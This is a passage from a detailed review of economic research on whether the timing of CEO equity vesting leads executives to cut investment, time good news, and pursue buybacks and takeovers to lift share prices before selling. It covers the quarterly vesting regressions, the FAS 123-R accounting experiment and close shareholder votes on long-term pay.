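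They call this evidence "far from definitive", and it is weaker than it may look. Operating expenses normally include R&D, so a cut in research should itself have lowered that ratio a little. The ratio showed no visible change, which suggests that the test can't detect effects this small. An executive might also cancel a doubtful research project without renegotiating the price of raw materials.

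Investment in later quarters is more informative. A chief executive who had cancelled wasteful projects would have little reason to restart them, but a good project that she had postponed would be worth resuming once her shares had vested. The researchers related vesting equity to the change in investment one, two and three quarters later. Adding up their estimates gives a rough path of investment for the median company after a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity.

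| Quarter | Gap in R&D | Gap in R&D plus net capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| Equity vests | −$119,000 | −$445,000 |
| One quarter later | −$191,000 | −$453,000 |
| Two quarters later | −$193,000 | −$115,000 |
| Three quarters later | −$70,000 | −$78,000 |

Each row shows how much less the company spends in that quarter than it would have without the extra vesting. R&D keeps falling for a quarter after the vesting date and recovers only in the third quarter, while total investment recovers sooner. The path is approximate because the estimates come from separate regressions, and half of the later ones are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, they imply a shortfall in total investment of about $1.1 million over the four quarters. The annualised figure of $1.8 million is higher because it assumes that the first quarter's gap lasts all year.

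The recovery fits myopia better than efficiency, and it suggests that executives mostly delay projects instead of abandoning them. But investment would also recover after a seasonal lull, so the recovery doesn't help to distinguish the effect of vesting from seasonal effects. The researchers expect delays to do more harm in growing or competitive industries, where an opportunity may be gone by the next quarter. They suggest that boards could spread vesting evenly over the four quarters of the year, which would leave executives with no single date to wait for.

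### Where the cuts were larger

If the cuts are myopic, they should be smaller where the executive has less to gain from them or more to lose. The researchers divided the sample at the median in several ways and ran the regression on each half. These are the estimates of *β* for R&D plus net capital expenditure:

| Characteristic | Lower half | Upper half | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
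|---|---|---|---|
| Share of company owned by institutions | −0.437 | −0.069 | 2% |
| Share owned by holders of at least 1 percent | −0.367 | −0.027 | 3% |
| Number of such holders | −0.465 | −0.024 | Under 1% |
| Age of chief executive | −0.006 | −0.397 | 1% |
| Age of company | −0.032 | −0.309 | 9% |
| Size of company | −0.045 | −0.173 | 38% |

Investors with large stakes have more reason to study a company's long-term value, so, in Stein's terms, they read less into current earnings. Vesting was associated with investment cuts about twice the average size at companies with few large shareholders, and with almost no cuts at companies with many. This doesn't rule out the efficiency hypothesis, because large shareholders may already have pressed the company to drop its worst projects, leaving the executive less waste to cut when her equity vests.

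Younger chief executives have more of their careers ahead of them, and a reputation for underfunding research could keep them from getting their next job. For executives younger than the sample median of 54, the estimate was close to zero. The efficiency hypothesis does not obviously explain this pattern, but Marinovic and Varas's model predicts it, because manipulation in the model increases as retirement approaches. With ordinary instead of net capital expenditure as the measure, however, the gap between younger and older executives could easily be due to chance.

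The stronger effect at older companies matches Stein's prediction for mature businesses. The researchers offer another explanation, that young companies have better projects and so lose more by cutting them. This would apply whether the cuts were myopic or efficient. The stronger effect at older companies is evidence against the timing hypothesis, though, because boards would have most reason to plan vesting dates around investment at companies with many opportunities.

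Evidence on company size is mixed. The estimate for smaller companies is so imprecise that they might have cut investment more than large ones did, or not at all. In a separate test on the whole sample, the effect grew with size. Size also overlaps with the other characteristics, since big companies tend to be older and to have more institutional investors. When the researchers removed the part of each characteristic that size could explain, the patterns held and the one for company age became clearer.

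### Later data and other countries

The four years of investment data include the financial crisis. London Business School's *Shortsighted strategies* quotes Alex Edmans as saying that good data on over 2,000 firms more than makes up for the short period. The large number of firms makes the estimates more precise, but it can't show whether chief executives behave the same way in calmer times.

No study found so far repeats the investment regression on later data. The closest support comes from a different kind of study, *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2019), which found that chief executives cut investment after companies brought option vesting forward to avoid an accounting charge.

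Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, used the same measure to study share buybacks and takeovers from 2006 to 2015. They studied these instead of investment because it is hard to tell whether an investment that a company never made would have created value. Long-run share returns don't isolate the effect of investment, since they depend on many other decisions, and a cut in investment has no announcement date from which to measure them. Even if the cuts destroyed value, the pay contract might still be the best one available, for the reason that Marinovic and Varas give.

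Dittmann, Li and colleagues (2025) challenge research of this type in *Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases*. They studied 2,377 American companies that bought back shares between 2006 and 2019. They confirmed that chief executives sell more shares when equity vests, which supports one of the assumptions behind the investment study. They also found that companies tend to buy back more shares in months when equity vests, but this link disappeared once they accounted for each company's calendar of earnings announcements and trading bans. Vesting and buybacks both tend to come soon after earnings announcements, so they coincide even if neither causes the other.

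They did not look at investment, and their criticism doesn't transfer directly to it. Trading bans stop a company from buying its own shares, but not from hiring researchers or ordering machines. The investment regression also already controls for seasonality by quarter. Still, the criticism shows that a vesting schedule the board set years earlier can coincide with other things the company does, and the same concern applies to seasonal investment.

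Studies outside the United States examine related features of pay rather than the date a chief executive's equity vests. A UK government research report cites some evidence that companies with earnings-per-share targets in their executives' contracts had lower capital expenditure. London Business School's *Do CEOs' performance targets lead to short-termism* describes a study of the FTSE All-Share, which covers most companies on the London market. The study found signs that targets influence performance but no clear evidence across the index that executives reach them by cutting investment. It noted that the targets may be so easy that executives don't need to cut investment to meet them.

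*Employee stock ownership plans and capital expenditures in China* comes closer to the American result. Among listed companies from 2011 to 2021, those with employee share plans had lower capital expenditure. The difference was larger where the shares vested sooner, where institutions held less of the company and where the chief executive was older. The last two patterns match the American subsample results. But the study compares companies with and without plans, or with different plans, rather than following investment around a vesting date, and a company that expects to invest less may be more likely to adopt a plan.

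*Equity incentive plans and R&D investment manipulation*, another Chinese study, uses data from 2014 to 2019 and finds that managers raised R&D, rather than cutting it, to depress the company's results. Weaker results led to lower performance benchmarks and lower exercise prices in their equity plans. American executives could have a similar motive around a new option grant, since a lower share price on the grant date means a lower strike price. Many of them receive new grants in the same quarter as old ones vest, and the investment regression doesn't control for new grants. If some executives were holding profits down before a new grant while others were pushing them up before a sale, the estimates would understate how much vesting alone reduces investment.

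## Natural experiments that changed executives' vesting periods

A seasonal pattern could explain part of the dip in investment that the quarterly study found. Natural experiments reduce this problem because an outside event changes executives' incentives at some companies but not at others, for reasons that have little to do with how much each company wants to invest. Two studies of American companies use such events. In one, an accounting rule led hundreds of companies to let options vest years early. In the other, close shareholder votes pushed some companies toward longer-term pay. If Stein is right, investment should fall after the early vesting and rise after the shift to longer-term pay.

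### An accounting rule that made options vest early

Until the mid-2000s, American companies could pay executives in options and disclose the cost only in footnotes, without deducting it from profit. In December 2004 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, adopted FAS 123-R. The new rule required companies to record the fair value of options as an expense, including unvested options that they had granted years earlier.

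Companies could avoid the charge on old options by making them vest before the rule took effect. Suppose our chief executive's company had unvested options worth $12 million that were due to vest over the next three years. Under the rule, it would record an expense of about $4 million a year. If the board made all the options vest before the deadline, the company would avoid that expense. Companies had to take a charge for accelerating options whose strike price was below the share price, but it was smaller than the expense they avoided.

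According to Ladika and Sautner, 723 companies accelerated their chief executives' options in this way. The accounting savings averaged 23 percent of net income. Acceleration also removed 78 percent of the chief executives' incentives from unvested equity, the largest fall at these companies in ten years.

Boards chose whether to accelerate vesting, so simply comparing companies that did with those that didn't would be misleading. Fast-growing companies, for example, tend to pay heavily in options, which gave them more reason to accelerate, and they also invest more. Ladika and Sautner dealt with this by using each company's compliance date.

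FAS 123-R applied from a company's first fiscal year starting after 15 June 2005. A company whose year ended on 30 June came under the rule on 1 July 2005, so its board had until the end of June to accelerate vesting. A company whose year ended on 31 May started its new year on 1 June, two weeks too early for the rule to apply, so its board had until the end of May 2006. Most companies had chosen their fiscal year-ends long before anyone proposed the rule.

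The researchers therefore used the fiscal year-end to predict whether a company would accelerate vesting in 2005, and then related that prediction to investment. A board's private reasons for accelerating, such as expecting a bad year, could not affect the prediction. In a 2014 draft, companies with year-ends from June to December were nearly 80 percent more likely to accelerate in 2005 than those with year-ends from January to May.

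Fiscal calendars differ by industry, and many retailers close their books in January. The researchers therefore measured each company's investment against its industry's. They also found no link between predicted acceleration and investment in the years before the rule. Any other explanation would have to involve something that lowered investment in 2005 itself, and only at companies with later year-ends.

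A company with a December year-end had to accelerate vesting by 31 December 2005, while one with a January year-end had only a month longer. Many chief executives probably knew by early 2005 that their options might vest early, so one who expected this in January 2006 had almost as much reason to cut investment in late 2005 as one whose options vested in December. Comparing the two groups would therefore tend to hide an effect of early vesting on investment.

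### The cut in investment and the sales afterward

Ladika and Sautner found that acceleration led chief executives to cut both capital expenditure and R&D. Total investment fell by $14 million at the median company that accelerated. Sautner reports in *What Do Financial Economists Know About Short Termism?* that, in the published estimate, a company's investment rate fell by 0.052, or 24 percent of a standard deviation, when the fraction of options it accelerated rose by one standard deviation. Sautner (2016) reports in *Do top executives behave myopically?* that a nearly identical estimate from an earlier version equals 41 percent of the average investment rate before the rule.

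Chief executives whose incentives shortened more made larger cuts in investment. Soon afterward, their companies reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the next year, the chief executives exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the shares they received. Stein's model predicts this sequence.

The higher earnings and the equity sales are weaker evidence than the cut in investment. Accelerating vesting removes an expense from later accounts, so earnings can look better even if investment hasn't changed. Option exercises would also rise after acceleration even if no one had tried to raise the share price.

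The estimates changed considerably between drafts. In the 2014 draft, which focused on capital expenditure, the cut at the median accelerating company was only $3 million, and the fall in R&D was not statistically significant. The estimated cut later rose to $14 million, probably in part because later versions added R&D to the main measure. The estimated increase in option exercises fell from sixfold in the 2014 draft to threefold in Sautner's 2016 summary and 65 percent in the final paper. The direction of each result stayed the same, but the sizes are uncertain.

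According to the draft, the cuts occurred only in industries with little competition, and mainly at companies that few analysts followed. Ladika and Sautner interpret this as myopia at companies where outside pressure on managers is weak. But the efficiency hypothesis could also explain it, because managers with few competitors have more room to waste money.

The later share returns fit myopia better. In the two years after 2005, companies that accelerated vesting trailed the stock market by about 14 percent after adjustment for risk, which one would not expect if they had cut only waste. However, this comparison is with the market as a whole and does not use the near-random deadlines, so other differences between the companies could explain the gap.

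### Other effects of the rule

The design is valid only if the deadline affected investment solely through early vesting. But FAS 123-R also changed companies' accounts and how they paid executives, and other researchers have found that investment rose after its adoption.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of SFAS-123R on corporate investment*, found that both R&D and capital expenditure were higher after the rule, and that companies that paid more in stock and options also invested more. They concluded that the rule discouraged opportunistic use of options. *The Effect of Financial Reporting Quality on Corporate Investment Efficiency* suggests another reason for higher investment. Companies that the rule affected heavily became less likely to underinvest and raised more new capital, and the improvement was greater at companies short of finance. Better accounts may have made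 investors more willing to fund these companies.

These findings are compatible with a cut in investment in the year of acceleration. Choi and colleagues compared investment before and after the rule, so their result can also reflect other changes over the same years, such as those in the wider economy. Ladika and Sautner compared companies that faced the rule at different times. If the rule raised investment by improving accounts, the companies that complied first should have benefited first, which would have made a cut at those companies harder to detect.

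The rule also weakened the incentives that many chief executives received from options. In *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang found that affected companies became about 8 percent less risky. They closed riskier lines of business and moved into safer ones that investors valued less highly relative to their assets. Their investment did not change significantly, so weaker option incentives probably don't explain the cut that Ladika and Sautner found.

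Investors' reaction to the new expense is a more serious problem for the design. In *Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets*, Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner (2018) found that analysts and investors reduced their valuations of companies that began recording option costs as an expense, even though underlying profitability had not changed and the companies had already disclosed the costs in footnotes. A chief executive who expected this reaction might have cut investment to support reported profit, even if none of her options had vested early. Companies with later year-ends faced the reaction sooner, so it could explain some of their cut in investment.

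The timing makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Companies with December year-ends first recorded the expense in 2006, so their executives would have had to act in advance to make a cut in 2005. Executives whose incentives shortened more also made larger cuts, which points to vesting, although companies with more unvested options also had more expense at stake. The finding also supports part of Stein's argument, because if investors mark down a company over a cost that was already public, a chief executive can reasonably expect a rise in reported profit to lift the share price.

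*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* finds that acceleration also made chief executives more likely to leave, and a change of leader can disrupt investment. Even if early vesting caused the whole cut in investment, the estimate applies only to companies whose decision to accelerate depended on the deadline. Companies that would never have accelerated might have reacted differently.

The episode doesn't test Laux's proposal, which combined early vesting with a ban on early exercise.

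### Close votes on long-term pay

Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied a change in the opposite direction. They found 808 shareholder proposals, voted on at American companies' annual meetings between 1997 and 2012, that asked the board to tie executives' pay more closely to long-run results. The proposals called for restricted stock, options that executives could not exercise in the short run, or long-term incentive plans. Most such plans hold back part of an award for several years and pay it only if the executive meets certain goals.

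About 55 percent of the proposals won less than 30 percent of the vote. Companies where such a proposal wins easily may differ in many ways from companies where it loses badly, but the differences should shrink close to the 50 percent line. In February 2005, for example, shareholders of the telecommunications equipment maker Lucent Technologies approved a proposal with 50.1 percent of the vote. Slightly fewer votes in favour would have defeated it, even if nothing else about Lucent had changed. Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, is therefore close to comparing companies assigned to the two groups at random.

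The researchers first measured each company's abnormal stock return on the day of the meeting, the return beyond what general market movements would predict. The table gives the difference in abnormal return between companies where the proposal passed and those where it failed.

| Votes compared | Number of proposals | Difference in return | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
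| Within 10 points of the threshold | 152 | 0.68% | 10% |
| Within 5 points | 65 | 1.42% | 3% |
| Within 2.5 points | 19 | 2.28% | 9% |
| All votes, using fitted curves | 808 | 1.14% | Under 1% |

At the median company in the sample, worth $14.2 billion, 1.14 percent is about $160 million. For votes that were not close, the gap was near zero, presumably because the share price already reflected the expected result.

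The 1.14 percent estimate is the most precise because it uses every vote. But most of those votes were far from the threshold, so the estimate depends on fitting curves through them to estimate the effect at 50 percent. The simpler comparisons need no curves but use few proposals, and all of them have the same sign. When the researchers repeated the test with a false threshold of 45 or 55 percent, the jump disappeared, as it should if passing the proposal caused it. The jump remained when they excluded meetings that had another close vote.

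### How boards changed pay

Shareholder proposals of this kind don't bind the board. Flammer and Bansal could not observe whether a board carried out a proposal, but they could observe the chief executive's pay afterward. Where a proposal narrowly passed, long-term pay as a share of the chief executive's total pay rose by 3.8 percentage points in the year of the vote, 6.4 points the year after and 10.1 points in the three years after that. Before the votes, long-term pay made up about a third of average pay in the sample.

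They also estimate that the dollar amount of long-term pay rose by about 20 percent in the year of the vote and 37 percent in the later years. These percentages are less reliable, because at least half of the chief executives received no long-term pay in the year before the vote. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, and the researchers' method of including these executives gives a lot of weight to those who went from no long-term pay to some.

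The votes therefore changed how much long-term pay executives received but did not necessarily lengthen the vesting period of any particular grant, so they are a less direct test of vesting than the accounting rule. Long-term pay in the study also includes payouts from incentive plans, which depend on performance as well as time.

### Research, profits and treatment of stakeholders

After a narrow win, R&D rose by 0.49 percent of assets in the year after the vote and by 0.43 percent in the three years after that. The later figure is about 11 percent of average R&D at the companies that reported any. Flammer and Bansal did not study capital expenditure.

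The extra research seems to have produced results. Two to four years after the vote, companies applied for about 3 percent more patents that were later granted, and those patents were cited more often. The share of exploratory patents, which mostly build on work new to the company, rose by 4.7 percentage points. More patents also fell into the most-cited or least-cited tenth of their field, as one would expect if the companies were taking greater technical risks. The patent data end in 2006, so they cover only some of the votes.

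In the year of the vote, operating income and sales growth dipped by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. Two to four years later, operating income was higher by 0.9 percent of assets and 1.9 percent of sales, and annual sales growth was higher by 3.9 percentage points. If there were no real effect, each gain this large would arise by chance about 5 or 6 percent of the time, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on pay or R&D.

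Flammer and Bansal also used ratings from Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini, a firm that counted companies' strengths in their treatment of employees, customers, the environment and society. Companies in the sample had 4.5 strengths on average. Two to four years after a narrow win, they had about 0.6 more. Of that increase, 0.4 concerned employees and most of the rest concerned the environment. The scores for customers and society barely changed. The researchers had expected this pattern, because staff training and health benefits pay off slowly, while charitable donations have little to do with an executive's time horizon.

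The results also bear on the efficiency hypothesis. If executives were already spending too much on long-term projects, more long-term pay should have encouraged further waste and lowered the company's value, but both its value and its R&D rose. The design shows only that the votes led to each outcome. As the researchers note, it can't show that the extra R&D produced the extra profit.

### What a close vote can and cannot establish

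The comparison depends on nobody controlling whether a close vote passes. If managers could block proposals that were about to pass narrowly, there would be unusually few votes just above 50 percent. Flammer and Bansal found no such gap. Management-sponsored proposals do show a jump at 50 percent, because managers tend to withdraw those they expect to lose.

The researchers also compared 17 characteristics of the companies before the vote, including size, profitability and pay, and found no significant differences near the threshold. With so few close votes, this test can miss real differences. For example, across all 808 proposals, institutions owned 6.8 percentage points more of the companies where the proposal passed. Among the 65 closest votes, the gap was still 4.0 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. Other gaps, such as the one in market value, nearly disappeared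 among the closest votes.

A valid comparison shows what happens when a proposal passes, but not why. The board may also take a defeat for management as a sign that shareholders are unhappy, and respond by watching executives more closely or changing its strategy. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of pay by using the votes to predict the shift toward long-term pay, and relating the predicted shift to the share price. This method assumes that the votes affected the share price only through pay, so it can't prove that they did.

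The results may not apply to other companies. They come from close votes, in which about half the shareholders wanted more long-term pay. If 80 percent opposed it, perhaps because the executives already had plenty, adding more might do no good. The companies were also large, with assets averaging more than seven times those of other listed companies, and Flammer and Bansal warn against extending the findings to companies without activist shareholders. They also don't conclude that short-term incentives are harmful, because executives without any would make too little effort in the short run.

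### Comparing the three designs

| Study | Change in incentives | Change in investment | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmans and colleagues | One standard deviation more equity vesting in a quarter | R&D plus net capital expenditure down 0.2% of assets, at an annual rate | 11% of average investment |
| Ladika and Sautner | One standard deviation more options accelerated | Investment rate down 0.05 | 41% of average investment, in the 2016 version |
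| Flammer and Bansal | Long-term pay proposal narrowly passes | R&D up 0.43% of assets | 11% of average R&D |

Investment falls when executives can sell more equity soon and rises when more of their pay depends on long-term results. The sizes of these effects are harder to compare because the studies measure different kinds of spending and different changes in incentives. The quarterly study covers ordinary vesting, which lets most chief executives sell only a small part of their equity. The accounting rule freed most of their unvested equity at once, and in the threshold model a larger sale makes a larger cut worthwhile for the executive. The votes changed pay for several years, and R&D stayed higher for as long as the researchers tracked it.

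Agreement between these studies is stronger evidence than any one of them because their weaknesses differ. A seasonal lull could produce the quarterly result, but it wouldn't affect whether a proposal wins 49.9 or 50.1 percent of the vote. Investors' reaction to the new option expense might explain some of the cut in 2005, but not why investment still dipped in quarters with more vesting several years later. A board's wider response to a lost vote can't explain the results for companies that accelerated options to avoid an accounting expense. If vesting and long-term pay don't affect investment, each study's result needs a separate explanation, and all the errors must be in the same direction.

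All three may still share some weaknesses. They cover only listed American companies, mostly in the 2000s. Sautner lists publication bias and personal bias among the caveats to research on short-termism. If other researchers tried similar designs, found nothing and left the work unpublished, the published studies would agree more closely than the full evidence does.

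## Earnings targets, news, buybacks and takeovers around vesting dates

Cutting research raises profit, but investors do not see the increase until the company publishes its accounts. Suppose our chief executive postpones research in the second quarter of 2026 and plans to sell shares on 18 May. The accounts for that quarter come out in late July, two months after her sale. To gain from the cut, she has to let investors know before she sells that earnings will be higher. She could also raise the share price without cutting research, for instance by releasing good news, having the company buy back its own shares or taking over another company.

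### What finance executives say

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78 percent would give up economic value for smooth earnings, and 55 percent would avoid starting a very valuable project if it made the company miss analysts' consensus (average) earnings forecast for the quarter. Edmans and colleagues, citing the same survey, report that 80 percent would cut spending on R&D, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

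Executives have little reason to admit this falsely, so the true shares could be higher. But the answers describe what executives would be willing to do, which may differ from what they actually do, and the 78 percent includes anyone who would give up even a little value. Smoothing earnings also differs from raising them, since a company that smooths its profits reports less than it could in good years.

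The executives' answers to Graham and colleagues concern earnings targets, not vesting dates, and few people would tell a researcher that they had postponed a project to get a better price for their shares. The answers supported the idea that companies manage earnings to influence the share price, but gave only modest support to explanations based on bonus plans or debt. That fits Stein's model, although a manager may want a high share price for reasons unrelated to selling her own shares.

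Graham and colleagues also report that the managers they surveyed would rather take economic actions that might do long-term harm than make accounting choices within the rules. The survey came soon after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, which may have made even legal accounting choices look risky. Edmans and colleagues cite a separate study that found that companies shifted from accounting adjustments to changes in spending after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting rules.

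Share prices offer a partial check on the survey. Bhojraj and colleagues, as described by Edmans and colleagues, compared two groups of companies. The first just beat analysts' forecasts with the help of low R&D, low advertising or aggressive accounting. The second just missed because they spent more on R&D or advertising or accounted more cautiously. The first group's shares did 2 to 4 percent better in the short term and 15 to 41 percent worse over the next three years. The companies that needed help to reach the forecast may have been weaker to begin with, so cuts may not explain the whole gap. But the short-term gain shows why an executive might think a cut is worthwhile.

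In a follow-up article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal claim that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the then-recent high-profile frauds did. That total depends on how much each company gives up, not only on how many executives are willing to give something up.

### Letting investors know before the sale

In their vesting paper, Edmans and colleagues looked at whether analysts raise their forecasts during quarters when the chief executive's equity vests. For companies with at least five analysts, they measured the change in the consensus forecast relative to the share price. Forecasts rose more when more equity vested, both over the whole quarter and up to the chief executive's last sale in it. The effect was small. At a share price of $60, one standard deviation more vesting equity went with a forecast rise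 of about half a cent per share.

This result makes two rival explanations of the investment dip less likely. If boards could foresee a poor quarter for investment several years ahead, analysts would surely expect it by the time it began. Analysts would also know about a regular seasonal lull. In either case, they would have no reason to raise their forecasts during the quarter.

Executives can influence analysts' forecasts through interviews, press releases or earnings guidance, a company's public statement about the earnings it expects. Guidance is the easiest of these to count. Edmans and colleagues cite research in which 47 percent of analysts with a forecast at the start of a quarter revised it within five days of guidance.

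Guidance counted as positive if it beat or matched analysts' expectations, or if it reported a favourable sales comparison. One standard deviation more vesting equity went with 0.04 more positive guidance events in the quarter, or one extra event in every 25 such quarters. For comparison, the reported average quarterly change is 0.07 events. Neither negative guidance nor the total changed measurably. The evidence on positive guidance is fairly weak, because a result this strong would arise by chance between 5 and 10 percent of the time if vesting had no effect. The evidence is somewhat stronger when the count includes neutral guidance.

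An executive who talks up earnings also has to avoid promising too much. Suppose analysts expect our chief executive's company to earn 50 cents a share, and postponing the research will raise actual earnings to 54 cents. If she leads them to expect 56 cents, she gets a better price in May, but the company misses the forecast in July, and executives believe that investors punish a miss severely. If she leads them to expect 53 cents, she gets most of the benefit and the company beats the forecast by a cent.

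Edmans and colleagues therefore predicted that vesting would make narrow beats, but not wide ones, more common. They defined a narrow beat as earnings that matched the forecast or exceeded it by up to one cent, which happened in 11.1 percent of quarters. Companies with more vesting equity were clearly more likely to meet or beat the forecast. For narrow beats, the increase was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and for wide beats it was not significant.

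The evidence that vesting affected narrow and wide beats differently is weak. The narrow estimate was significant at the 10 percent level and the wide one just missed that threshold, but the two were similar in size, and the effect on wide beats was larger in percentage points. The paper also reports that one standard deviation more vesting equity raised the chance of a narrow beat by 4 percentage points. Its estimates imply an increase of about 0.3 or 0.4 of a point, which is roughly 4 percent of the usual 11.1 percent chance. The overall link between vesting and meeting the forecast is credible, but the evidence that executives aim for a one-cent margin is thin.

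### Selling after good guidance

In quarters with vesting equity, positive guidance and at least one sale, chief executives sold much of their stock soon after the guidance. Edmans and colleagues compared the timing of these sales with an even spread over the quarter.

| Trading days after positive guidance | Share of the quarter's sales | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 11.5% | 6.2% |
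| Up to 5 | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| Up to 10 | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| Up to 15 | 55.6% | 32.9% |
| Up to 20 | 67.0% | 43.2% |

(The paper's text mentions 43 percent in discussing the 15-day window, but that is the even-spread figure for 20 days.)

Some of this clustering would occur even if guidance had nothing to do with the sales. About 80 percent of the guidance came out with an earnings announcement, and most companies let insiders trade only for a short time after announcements, so their chief executives could not have spread their sales evenly. Edmans and colleagues accept this but argue that it doesn't matter, because an executive benefits from good guidance whether or not she chose when to sell. The table supports that limited claim. Showing that executives time their sales to follow good guidance would require comparing these sales with sales after earnings announcements that came without it.

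### Can $24,000 explain it?

Share prices rose by an average of 2.5 percent relative to the market in the three days around positive guidance. The average chief executive sold $958,414 of equity in the 20 trading days that followed, so Edmans and colleagues estimated the gain at $23,960. That is less than two weeks' pay at the average salary in their sample.

They argue that small sums can change what wealthy people do. In research they cite, the median gain per security from illegal insider trading in the 1980s was $17,628, or about $35,000 in 2008 prices, and people risked prosecution for it. Another study found that meeting fees averaging $1,000 improved directors' attendance at board meetings. Neither comparison is close, because the insider traders broke the law, which makes them hardly typical of chief executives, and directors who attend meetings are doing what the company wants.

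The gain is better compared with what the executive gives up. She gives up almost nothing by issuing guidance unless the company later misses the raised forecast, so $24,000 is ample reason to offer it. An investment cut costs her more because it lowers the value of the shares she keeps. The median company in the sample had a market value of about $840 million, and one standard deviation more vesting equity was associated with roughly $1.1 million less investment over four quarters. If the delay destroys value equal to half that amount, the company is worth $550,000 less, a fall of 0.07 percent. An executive with median holdings, about $15 million of vested and unvested equity, then loses about $10,000 and still comes out ahead.

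The average holding is $76 million, a figure raised by a few very large owners. With that much stock, she would lose $50,000 and should leave the budget alone. The $24,000 also assumes that investors would not otherwise have heard the good news before she sold. If she only brought forward news they would have heard by then, the cut in research earned her less than $24,000. However, the figure leaves out what she may gain from interviews and press releases. A sum of this size can explain small cuts in projects that are barely worth doing, but not why an executive would sacrifice an important one.

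### Moving good news into the vesting month

Companies choose when to announce discretionary news, such as a planned expansion, while other news has to come out at a particular time. Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic news releases in equity vesting months*, found that chief executives released 20 percent more discretionary news in months when their vesting schedules suggested that they would sell equity. The increase came only from positive news, and non-discretionary news did not increase.

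Companies released less news in the months before and after a vesting month. This suggests that executives partly held news back or brought it forward instead of producing more. The share price rose only temporarily. In a 2014 draft with the same title, Edmans and colleagues reported that the shares also became easier to trade for a time and that chief executives sold soon after the releases.

A monthly comparison is open to the objection Dittmann and colleagues raised about buybacks, that vesting and other company events both follow the earnings calendar. Companies may save announcements for the weeks after their results, when equity also tends to vest. A quarterly calendar would also produce a busy month between two quieter ones. But the calendar alone would not obviously favour good news over bad, so it is an incomplete explanation.

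Timing a press release does little damage to the company. Investors who buy while the price is temporarily high lose roughly what the sellers gain. The limited damage may also explain why even small amounts of vesting equity seem to affect when companies release news. In their later study of buybacks and takeovers, Edmans and colleagues found that those decisions depended on how much equity vested, whereas news releases also responded to whether any vested at all.

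### Buybacks and takeovers

When a company buys back its own shares, the price usually rises, because investors take the purchase as a sign that managers think the shares are cheap. Edmans and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity raised the chance of a buyback in a given month by 1.2 percentage points, from the usual 24.5 percent. They collected the buyback data by hand from company filings, since the standard database reports only quarterly figures. The extra buying came to about $0.5 million a month at a company of average size.

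The same increase in vesting equity raised the chance of announcing a takeover by 0.2 percentage points, from a usual 5.7 percent. The link appeared only for takeovers paid for entirely in cash, which investors like best. When a buyer announced an all-cash deal, its share price rose by 1.42 percent on average, compared with 0.45 percent for an all-stock deal.

These results could follow from the investment cuts, because a company that spends less on research has more cash for buybacks and takeovers. The researchers therefore excluded every quarter in which investment fell. The link with buybacks remained strong. The link with takeovers stayed statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the test, but not in the other two, where the sample was much smaller.

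Dittmann and colleagues find that the link between vesting and buybacks disappears after adjusting for the earnings calendar, and this finding is harder to answer. Edmans and colleagues report that the link remains when they measure both by the quarter. Every quarter contains one earnings announcement, so the timing of announcements within the quarter can't easily explain that result, though a seasonal pattern in vesting and buybacks could. Whether vesting leads to more buybacks is still in dispute.

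Edmans and colleagues estimate that a chief executive gains $58,250 from a buyback announcement and $28,562 from a takeover. They multiply the average price rise by all the equity that vests in a year, so the figures are too high for an executive who sells only part of it just after the announcement.

In vesting months, chief executives sold twice as much stock in the 20 trading days after a buyback announcement as in the 20 days before. The researchers consider this hard to reconcile with a belief that the shares are underpriced, since chief executives are selling their own shares during the company's buyback. But an executive may sell shares she thinks are slightly underpriced to hold less of her wealth in one company. Trading bans that end around the announcement would also produce some of the same pattern.

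### Why later returns can reveal lost value

A fall in research spending does not show whether the lost research was valuable, and a fall in the share price two years later could have many causes. Buybacks avoid this difficulty because the company is buying something with a market price. Suppose a company has a million shares that are really worth $50 each but trade at $60. If it spends $6 million to buy back 100,000 of them, its value falls from $50 million to $44 million, which leaves $48.89 for each of the 900,000 remaining shares. The shareholders who stayed have lost $1.11 a share to those who sold.

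If the shares had really been worth $70, the same purchase would have left $71.11 for each remaining share. Later returns therefore show whether the company paid too much, even if the buyback didn't cause the price to fall. To judge an investment cut by later returns, one also needs to know what caused them.

A takeover has an exact announcement date and may transform the company, so Edmans and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute a good part of the later return to it. Their example is Bazaarvoice, a software company that bought its competitor PowerReviews in June 2012. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued on antitrust grounds. Bazaarvoice had to sell PowerReviews, and its shares fell below $7. Internal messages showed that executives had wanted to eliminate their main competitor.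 The case illustrates how insiders can sell before a deal goes wrong, but it does not establish that they made the deal in order to sell.

The table shows how much lower a company's return was in each year after the event when one standard deviation more equity had vested. Returns are measured against either the whole stock market or companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance. An asterisk marks estimates that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if there were no effect. Some figures are approximate because the researchers converted only some of their estimates into percentages, and the rest are scaled in proportion.

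| Year after the event | Buybacks, against the market | Buybacks, against similar companies | Takeovers, against the market | Takeovers, against similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.44%* | −0.35%* | −0.25% | −0.20% |
| Second | −0.44%* | −0.35%* | −0.24% | −0.11% |
| Third | −0.19% | +0.14% | −0.28% | −0.07% |
| Fourth | −0.03% | +0.02% | −0.22% | −0.25% |

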